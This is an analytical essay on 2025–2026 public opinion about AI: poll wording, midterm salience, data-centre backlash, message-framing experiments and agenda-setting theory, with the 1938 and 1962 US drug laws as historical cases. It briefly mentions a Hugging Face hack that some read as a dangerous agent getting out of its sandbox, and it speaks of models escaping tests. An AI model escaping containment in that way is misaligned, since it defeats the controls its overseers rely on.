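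The institute's highest figures came from a different format, in which respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Suppose that 10% of respondents agree with everything, and that the other 90% split 60 to 40 in favour of a law. Then 64% will agree that Congress should pass it. If the pollster reads the opposite statement to another group, 46% will agree that Congress should not pass it. The two results add up to 110% because each includes the 10% who agree with everything.

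Forced choices, in which respondents pick one of two positions, remove the bias toward agreeing with whatever statement a poll presents. But they can make people choose between aims they would like to combine. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said that AI regulation should give priority to protecting the public interest and 19% said promoting innovation, according to Fox News (2026). Many of the 80% may want innovation as well. Politicians learn most from a forced choice when both options are serious and each has a drawback.

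Wording matters less for trends, because respondents' tendency to agree inflates earlier and later results alike, but more when people have no settled view. Rethink Priorities worried in 2023 that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which respondents form on the spot. Opinions in 2026 were probably firmer, after three more years of news and chatbots, but few voters are likely to have thought much about the difference between mandatory and voluntary model review.

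Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. The AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels that anyone could join, and found that 41% of respondents aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Pew, which recruits its panel by random sampling, found that under-30s were about as concerned as the oldest group. The two polls used different questions and age bands, but Pew's result is the more reliable guide to what young Americans think.

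### How much AI matters to voters

In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus, according to Navigator Research. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest increase for any issue the pollster tested that year. Most of the increase came within about two months, when the news was full of hacking incidents, the resignation at Anthropic and an election campaign in which candidates attacked data centres. It is unclear from the polling which of these mattered most. By October AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose.

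Polls on AI as a voting issue produced figures from 1% to 56%, mainly because they let people name different numbers of issues. The lowest figure came from a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, in which AI ranked last among the things that had driven people's votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported the result from a webinar with the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan. In October, NBC News asked people for the most important issue facing the country (*It was a data center election after all*, Reason, 2026). Echelon Insights asked for first and second choices from a list of issues (*June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). In a Pew survey, registered voters rated each issue separately (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). An NBC News exit poll also used ratings and produced the highest figure.

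| What respondents did | Published | Share for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Chose what had driven their vote | November 2026 | 1% (AI) |
| Chose the country's most important issue | October 2026 | 3% (AI data centres) |
| Chose a first and a second issue | June 2026 | 4% (AI) |
| Chose five priorities for the president and Congress | October 2026 | 21% (AI) |
| Rated each issue's importance to their vote | October 2026 | 44% "very important" (AI) |
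| Rated each issue as a factor in their vote for Congress | November 2026 | 56% "crucial" or "major" (AI and data centres) |

Ratings make every issue look important because voters can call more than one issue crucial. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about 9 in 10 called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). In Pew's survey, 84% rated the economy very important and 44% said the same of AI, which ranked eleventh of 16 issues. When AP's voters had to name one top issue, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

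The exit-poll figure of 56% combines the 23% of voters who said "crucial" and the 33% who said "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. News outlets disagree about what these voters were rating. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was data centres, Reason says AI data centres, and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says AI and data centres. If voters heard "AI data centers", many of them were probably thinking about buildings, not AI models.

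AP's finding that about a quarter of voters called AI a crucial factor may be the same result as the 23%. In 2025, the research company SSRS ran a single voter poll for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC, according to CBS News (2025). If they shared a poll again in 2026, AP's figure is not independent support for the 23%.

Some commentators took NBC's 3% as proof that the "data center election" was a myth. Reason replied that nobody would have given that answer in 2024, and that voters angry about data centres might have chosen the cost of living, the most popular answer. Both sides have a point, since an issue can grow quickly and still decide few votes.

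AI was a low priority for voters, but there was still support for action against AI companies. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, Mills reported. A legislator might conclude from these results that regulating AI would be popular but that failing to regulate it would lose few votes.

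### Electricity bills, jobs and AI itself

Americans' opposition to data centres rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer in polls by the Annenberg centre, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In the midterm exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. These results matter for AI safety only to the extent that people object to AI rather than to noise or utility bills.

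Distrust of AI was a minority complaint in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults that let people explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. Reason, by contrast, states that voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity. People mention only what comes to mind first in such answers, so some who said "environment" may also worry about electricity bills.

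The AI Policy Institute's question about local data centres suggests that AI itself plays a larger part. The safeguards that cut support for a ban from 57% to 38% covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, but not cheaper electricity or less noise. Rules on AI therefore seem to have made a data centre acceptable to about a fifth of respondents. Some may have liked the compromise, and others may have cared only about retraining workers, so the 19-point drop is better read as an upper limit on the effect of fears about AI safety in that question.

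Concern about jobs links people's views of data centres to their views of AI. Mills reported that people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, heard young union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were just starting. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* connects opposition to data centres with living costs and fears that AI will take jobs. In the CBS News survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. A general dislike of AI could produce both answers, so this does not prove that fear for jobs causes the wider pessimism.

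Fears about safety are common when pollsters ask about AI without mentioning data centres. When Navigator Research asked Americans to choose their top two concerns, 44% picked safety and security, compared with 35% each for the economy and society. That category covers scams and cyberattacks as well as dangerous weapons and AI that threatens humanity, so the 44% figure doesn't measure how many people fear extinction in particular.

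### Britain

British opinion is about as wary and has changed slowly. A June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults for King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK found that 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. The share who saw more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34% (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026). With about 2,000 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points, so the four-point rise is probably real but small.

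The British figure of 52% equals the share of Americans who told Pew that same month that they were more concerned than excited, but the two publics may not be equally worried. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37% chose it, whereas only 14% of the British respondents fell outside the two main answers. Pew's figure for concern would almost certainly have been higher if its respondents had been made to choose a side.

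In the Deltapoll survey, 42% of British respondents said they deliberately limit how much they use AI. The most common reasons were privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for their current way of working (22%), not fear of extinction. Even if they wanted to avoid AI altogether, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible. Only 29% felt positive about AI, compared with 51% for wind turbines and 63% for the National Health Service.

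As in the United States, young people are wary of AI even though they are familiar with it. Generation Z, the youngest adults in the survey, were more likely than millennials and baby boomers to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use. They too saw more risks than benefits, although many described themselves as confident or excited about the technology.

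## Experiments on messages about AI's benefits and dangers

People who see AI as dangerous tend to want it regulated, but fear may not be the reason. Distrust of large companies, for example, could make someone both fear AI and support regulation. Several research teams have tried to separate these explanations by controlling what people read before answering survey questions. Most of the messages they tested changed opinions modestly, and the most frightening ones were not always the best at increasing support for regulation or getting people to act.

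### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, researchers divide people into groups at random and show each group a different message. Usually one group, the control group, reads nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because chance decides who reads what, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, trust in companies and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If people who read about a danger then support regulation more than the control group does, either the message caused the difference or chance did. The estimated effect is a subtraction:

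effect of a message = average answer of the people who read it − average answer of the control group

To judge whether chance is a plausible explanation, researchers calculate how often a difference this large would appear if the message had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. Many also preregister their hypotheses and planned analysis, publishing them before collecting data so that they cannot test twenty outcomes and report only the most striking one.

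Random assignment supports causal claims only about the effects of the message. If researchers also ask how a message made people feel, and find that angry readers were more willing to act, that link is still a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign anger.

### Messages about AI's energy use

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested a positive and a negative message about AI and energy on 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The positive message said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy policies and cleaner power. The negative message said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Respondents answered on scales from −100 to 100.

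| Question | Control group's average | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good or bad for the environment? | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good or bad for humanity? | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling? | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

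The texts changed support for regulation only about a fifth as much as they changed beliefs about AI's effect on the environment. The control group thought AI would be slightly good for the environment, whereas people who read the negative text thought it would be clearly bad. Support for regulation was about 42 in the control group, 47 among people who read the negative text and 37 among those who read the positive one. Both groups of readers still favoured stricter rules on average. The smaller effect on support for regulation suggests that most of that support was based on something other than AI's energy use.

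The effects on support for regulation are also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted that the negative text would raise support, so they tested only for an increase, which gave a p-value of 0.027. Testing for a change in either direction gives 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The positive text's effect was not significant by either test. The negative text probably raised support a little, and the positive text may have lowered it.

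The effect on subsidies was much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance. The control group was close to neutral on subsidies, so many respondents may have had no firm opinion and been easier to persuade. The positive text also fit the question unusually well, because it described AI saving energy in buildings and the subsidy was for AI that heats and cools them. A text about AI in medicine might not have raised support for this subsidy at all, so the result may not apply to public spending more broadly.

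Because the experiment was about the environment, it provides little direct evidence on how people respond to warnings about loss of control. But some of its effects extended beyond the environment. The negative text mentioned only electricity and emissions, yet it made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity. The positive text, which was about buildings, made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. People seem to treat very different technologies as one thing called "AI", so a campaign about power use could affect views of AI in general. It made little difference whether a text cited a scientist or a news article.

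### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this fear in three preregistered experiments in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News, the 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits.

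The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that respondents stayed much more concerned about problems such as bias and job losses than about threats to humanity's survival, even after reading about those threats.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger makes people worry less about another. It does not settle whether extinction warnings distract politicians or journalists. Survey respondents can say they are "very concerned" about every risk, but a legislative committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction can't use that hearing to examine biased hiring software.

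### Fear, hope and support for rules

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared frightening and hopeful messages about human extinction from AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

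The fearful article raised people's estimates of extinction risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% of people rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The fearful article also led to the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, but this time the hopeful article had the highest average. The differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's result partly to readers finding it more credible and being more confident that regulation would work. Fear still seems to have increased support, since more frightened readers were also more supportive of regulation.

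The most frightening message could win the least support for rules if it also makes the problem seem hopeless. Suppose that 40% of people think AI poses a serious danger and half of those people think rules would reduce it, so 20% hold both beliefs. A frightening article might raise the share who see a serious danger to 60%, but leave only 30% of them thinking rules would help. The share with both beliefs would fall to 18%. If a gentler article raised the share who see a serious danger to only 50%, but 60% of them thought rules would help, 30% would hold both beliefs. The example is exaggerated, since no article in Roniger's study lowered support for regulation.

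Political views also affect whether fear leads to support for regulation. In Roniger's data, Republicans saw more risk from AI but supported regulating it less. Making such voters more afraid may do little to increase their support for regulation if they doubt that government can help.

Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article could explain its effect. The most important finding for the dispute over messages is that people who read any of the articles about catastrophic risk supported regulation more than people who read none.

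### What makes people act

People can express support for regulation in a survey with little effort, and a politician may safely ignore that support unless they also sign petitions, go to meetings or change their votes. Campaigners therefore want to know which messages lead people to act.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential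 risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

This ranking does not show that extinction messages fail, because the study had no control group that read nothing. Even the lowest-ranked message could have made respondents more willing to act than they would have been without it. Wording can also affect a theme's score when the score rests on only three messages. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one line, in which someone described how an AI therapist had left them unsure what was real.

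Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, used random assignment instead. In March 2026 it tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people in Britain. It reported in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that AI's environmental effects were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, even though people mention them most often without prompting, and extinction came last. Anger, not fear, was the emotion most closely associated with action.

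Different messages worked best in the two tests, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental message. The results on jobs may differ because of the country or the method. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks this way could choose a message about jobs as the most compelling and still do nothing, which would fit the British result.

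Before people act, they need to believe that a danger is real and that rules would help, but they also need something to do and a reason to think it will matter. Social Change Lab points out that a data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and officials who can approve or reject it. Residents can object at the hearing, but there is no equivalent hearing on superintelligence. The environmental argument may therefore have done well because it gave people something specific to oppose, not because they consider power use a graver danger than extinction.

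Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so its low rank is probably not an accident of one survey. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, so they may dismiss a message that reminds them of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

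The first explanation, that people refuse to think about dying, is the weakest. The paper reports that stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots produced a surge of public interest in August 2025, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which describe deaths on a vast scale, also did moderately well. It seems more likely that people respond badly to dangers they cannot picture. Trippenbach and colleagues say something similar about nuclear war, which they think people in 1983 could imagine because many remembered bombed cities.

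### Why AI has not polarised voters

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined why so few politicians had tried to turn worry about AI into votes by taking sides on it. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three versions of a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy, while a control group read no statement. The optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one did some of both.

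In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. As with Brodeur and colleagues' texts, the statements changed the size of the majority but did not reverse it.

Respondents could also choose one of three petitions to sign, or none. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered this share by about 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to act, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition.

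The statements also made people's views less extreme. The pessimistic and optimistic statements each mostly affected people who had held the opposite view of AI. Among people willing to sign a petition, those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues infer that a party gains little from taking an extreme position on AI, because voters move towards the middle when they hear about it. They add that nobody yet knows who will gain and lose most from AI, so parties do not know which voters to appeal to.

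This is a plausible account of 2024, but the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, overstates the result. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, and a politician who wants to mobilise worried voters would use neither. Respondents also had no familiar party to side with or against, because the politician was fictitious, and issues often polarise once people learn where their own party stands. The statements were about jobs and robots, so the experiment does not show how voters would respond to a party that campaigned against data centres, as candidates did in 2026.

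### From surveys to real politics

Most of these experiments measured opinions a few minutes after people read one message, but Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later. By then the statements had no detectable effect on which policies people wanted. The American election and the collapse of the German government happened in between and may have masked the effects, but real campaigns also compete with other news. Campaigners can repeat a message many times, which might make its effects last longer or might bore people.

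Most participants in these experiments read only one side's message, whereas people in real campaigns hear from both sides. The closest Battiston and colleagues came to testing a debate was the balanced statement, which contained both hopeful and worrying claims. It raised demand for government intervention, but by less than the pessimistic statement did. A worrying message may therefore keep some of its effect when people hear a reply, though reading one politician's balanced statement is different from watching two campaigns attack each other.

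Stated intentions are another weak guide to behaviour. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, nearly 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org when the survey offered them a link at the end. If the people who follow through respond to messages differently from the other 40%, a ranking of messages based on intentions could be wrong about the people who matter most to a campaign. To address this, Social Change Lab proposed measuring actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, alongside stated intentions in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects.

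Some of the researchers also want to influence the debate they study. Trippenbach and one of his three co-authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety. Social Change Lab's proposal promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Such researchers have a reason to find out what works, since a campaign based on a false result would waste money. But they also write the messages, and a team that already doubts extinction warnings might unintentionally write dull ones. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, because it commits researchers to an analysis plan but doesn't control how well they write the messages.

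### Whether to lead with extinction

The experiments bear on a dispute among people who want stronger AI rules. Some want to lead with extinction or loss of control, which they consider the most serious danger. Others want to lead with jobs, children or data centres and hope the resulting pressure also produces rules for frontier AI.

The case for campaigning on everyday harms rests mainly on the two mobilisation tests, in which messages about extinction ranked last both times. Trippenbach and colleagues add that warnings about extinction had been prominent for three years without producing a mass movement. They argue that campaigns about jobs and children could make AI a more prominent political issue, and so create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

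Supporters of leading with extinction can reply that the public has hardly heard the argument. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap". If so, extinction messages may rank low because they are unfamiliar, and repeating them could help. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that most people already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet treat it as a top priority. It urges those who fear a catastrophe to speak candidly about it with friends and colleagues, because people learn which views are reasonable from those they trust. The experiments did not test this approach, since their messages came from strangers.

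Roniger's results also support this side, because all three of her articles about catastrophic risk raised support for regulation. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports an even larger response in a pilot study. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But participants were judging their own change and could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for, so these figures are much weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

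Another argument for leading with extinction is that a movement tends to get what it asks for. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people support AI regulation for very different reasons, and safety is not the main one. People who join a campaign over water use may leave once the company promises to recycle its water. People who join over jobs may want a tax on robots, which would do nothing to stop a dangerous model from escaping a test. Campaigners who lead with everyday harms therefore risk winning laws that don't reduce the risk of extinction, but a campaign about extinction would not win any laws if nobody joined it.

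Campaigners could also combine immediate harms and catastrophic risks in one message. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners made a global danger easier to grasp by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for AI. In July and August 2026, the company had focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women turn dials to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script began with present concerns such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed rules.

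In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face hack. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Most had not heard of the hack, which may help explain why it barely affected national polls.

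This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because focus groups are small and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason for the improvement. A proper test would randomly assign people to scripts that differ only in whether they include the incident.

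Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included safety testing by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If this pattern holds more widely, campaigners do not need to convince voters that AI could cause extinction to win their approval for such rules. They may still need to convince some voters of that danger before those voters will treat the rules as a priority, because a voter who sees only everyday harms might be just as happy with a law about chatbots for children.

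## How public alarm opens and closes chances to legislate

Even when voters treat AI as a priority, legislators need a proposal they can pass and a reason to pass it now. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, describes how rarely these conditions coincide. Kingdon's multiple streams model is widely used to explain why public alarm sometimes leads to a law within months and sometimes to nothing.

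### Three streams and a window

As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, Kingdon treated three activities as separate streams that can occur in any order: politicians noticing a problem, officials working out solutions, and politicians picking the best one. He rejected the idea, which people often have, that these happen in sequence.

The problem stream contains all the conditions that policymakers could treat as problems. They give serious attention to only a few, usually after a striking statistic, an unfavourable report on an existing programme or a disaster. The policy stream contains proposals that researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups draft and circulate for years, until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Kingdon called this process "softening". The politics stream contains the national mood, pressure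 from organised groups, and changes in who holds office.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. Somebody still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They may be senators, lobbyists or campaigners, and they typically have a favourite solution and wait for a problem that would justify it. Kingdon took this idea from a 1972 theory of how organisations make decisions, described in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably.

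Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. A window can close because the problem seems fixed, the effort seems hopeless, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or nobody can agree on a single proposal, according to a summary of Kingdon in Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*. Attention can fade within weeks, but a major bill can take years to draft, so campaigners who start drafting after a disaster will often finish too late.

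The model is better at explaining laws after they pass than at predicting them, because almost any law can be described as a meeting of three streams once the outcome is known. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* the criticism that many studies using the model lack rigour and do not define or measure its concepts consistently. The model is still useful as a checklist of obstacles, such as a missing proposal or a hostile president, to look for before concluding that the public did not care enough.

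### Which events focus attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. An oil spill fits this definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies it to COVID-19, which fits badly because experts had expected a pandemic and the disease spread worldwide over months.

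Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance whether an event will hold attention. DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters do not lead governments to consider new action, and that a single event tends not to open a window for policy change. A window is more likely to open as experience of a problem accumulates. Severe and unexpected events have more influence, but the way people explain an event also matters, because an explanation narrows the range of plausible remedies.

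The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 meets most of Birkland's conditions for a "focusing event". It was sudden and unusual, it harmed an identifiable company, and it suggested that worse could follow. But most people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of it, so the public and policymakers did not learn of it at the same time. Other AI harms are too gradual to qualify. If AI slowly reduces hiring, for example, the evidence will be a series of employment statistics rather than a single event. Birkland has observed that the term suggests something blurry coming into focus, but people disagreed about whether the hack showed a badly built sandbox or a dangerous agent.

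### The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Under a 1906 law, American companies could sell new medicines without showing that they were safe. Officials in Franklin Roosevelt's government drafted a stricter bill in 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland sponsored it. Medicine makers and newspapers that carried their advertisements fought it, and legislators disagreed about which agency should police drug advertising. By the summer of 1937, a version had passed the Senate but was stuck in the House.

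That autumn, the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug that treats bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had grounds to seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the sale would have been legal.

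Congress responded by adding a requirement to the bill that companies send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In March 1938 a separate law settled the dispute over who would regulate advertising by giving most of that job to the Federal Trade Commission. Roosevelt signed the bill in June as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The second law began as an attempt to lower drug prices. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry, and in 1961 he introduced a bill that would have required companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs worked. In June 1962 other senators' staff and Kennedy administration officials met without Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker version.

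On 15 July, The Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Kefauver's staff had given the newspaper the story. Americans soon learned that the company seeking approval had already distributed more than two million tablets to doctors for supposed trials. In August Kennedy asked for a stronger bill, and the Senate passed one unanimously. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the story appeared.

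| Event | Stream | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Officials draft a stricter drug bill, 1933 | Policy | A bill that Congress could amend after the deaths |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | Problem | A visible case of harm from an untested drug |
| Congress settles the advertising dispute, March 1938 | Politics | Removal of an obstacle in the House |
| Kefauver's hearings and bill, 1959–61 | Policy | A ready requirement that companies prove drugs work |
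| Thalidomide story, July 1962 | Problem | Public alarm about drug testing |
| Kennedy asks for a stronger bill, August 1962 | Politics | Presidential support and a reason for opponents to give way |

The two disasters affected the contents of the laws differently. The elixir exposed a gap in the law, and the new safety requirement filled it. This does not fit a strict version of Kingdon's model well, because the most important part of the solution came after the disaster, though legislators had an existing bill to put it in. Thalidomide was also a safety disaster, but it exposed no such gap in the approval rules, since the 1938 Act had already allowed Kelsey to block the drug. The 1962 law's main addition was a requirement to prove that a drug works, because Kefauver had that proposal ready. His patent plan, which would have hurt the industry more, was not enacted.

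The merits of the 1962 law are still disputed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that it had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them more effective. Its defenders reply that the number was falling before the law took effect. The law also strengthened the rules on informed consent in drug trials. That change did address what had happened with thalidomide, because many of the Americans who took the tablets did not know they were experimental.

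These two cases show how a disaster can get a stalled bill passed, but they don't show how often that happens. Historians remember them because laws followed. A fair estimate would also count the drug disasters and scandals after which Congress did nothing.

### Why demand for action falls

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public interest in a domestic problem tends to pass through five stages. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Dramatic events then alarm the public, which is enthusiastic about solving the problem. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines, and finally the issue drops out of view. Gupta (2015) quotes his central claim, that public perception of most crises reflects a cycle of interest and "increasing boredom" more than changes in real conditions.

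Downs also thought that a problem is usually worse before the public discovers it than afterwards. But if AI systems keep becoming more capable, public interest could peak in a year of minor incidents and fade as the danger grows.

Government activity seems to follow the cycle. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that government organisations were most active when public concern was at its highest or just afterwards. Laws passed in response to public concern can also outlast it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which remained in force after public attention had faded. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the Act substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

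Demand for action can also fall because the government has acted. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm enough. Let *P\** be the amount of policy the public wants, *P* the amount it has, and *R* its demand for more. Then:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

Suppose voters want AI regulation at 8 on a ten-point scale and current law is at 2, so demand for more regulation is 6. If Congress passes an act that moves the law to 6, demand falls to 2, although nobody has become less afraid of AI. If a frightening incident also raises what voters want to 10, demand falls only to 4.

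Wlezien tested the idea on American federal spending, using surveys that asked whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount. He subtracted the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little". Between 1977 and 1991, each 1% rise in money approved for defence went with a fall of about 2.7 points in this measure, after he accounted for changing attitudes to the Soviet Union. For five social programmes, the fall was only about 0.18 points. The model worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, where people seemed to know or care less about the government's decisions.

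AI regulation would follow the same pattern only if several conditions held. Voters would need to notice new rules, and a clause deep in a defence bill is easy to miss. Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) describes research by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka which found that newspapers and television gave the public a good signal of the direction of policy. The type of issue also matters. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues find that opinion follows the thermostat model on partisan issues but moves differently on non-partisan issues and long cultural shifts. AI was only partly partisan in 2026, with majorities of both parties in favour of stricter rules.

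Downs would attribute a fall in demand for AI regulation to boredom or worry about costs, while Wlezien would attribute it to satisfaction with a new law. Downs's explanation would be likelier if no new law had passed, but Wlezien's might be right if demand fell after a well-publicised one. So far demand has risen, which fits both theories. Wlezien's thermostat model predicts a rise if AI alarms people while federal law stays much the same, and Downs's cycle predicts one in its early part.

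### Quiet politics and the influence of leaders

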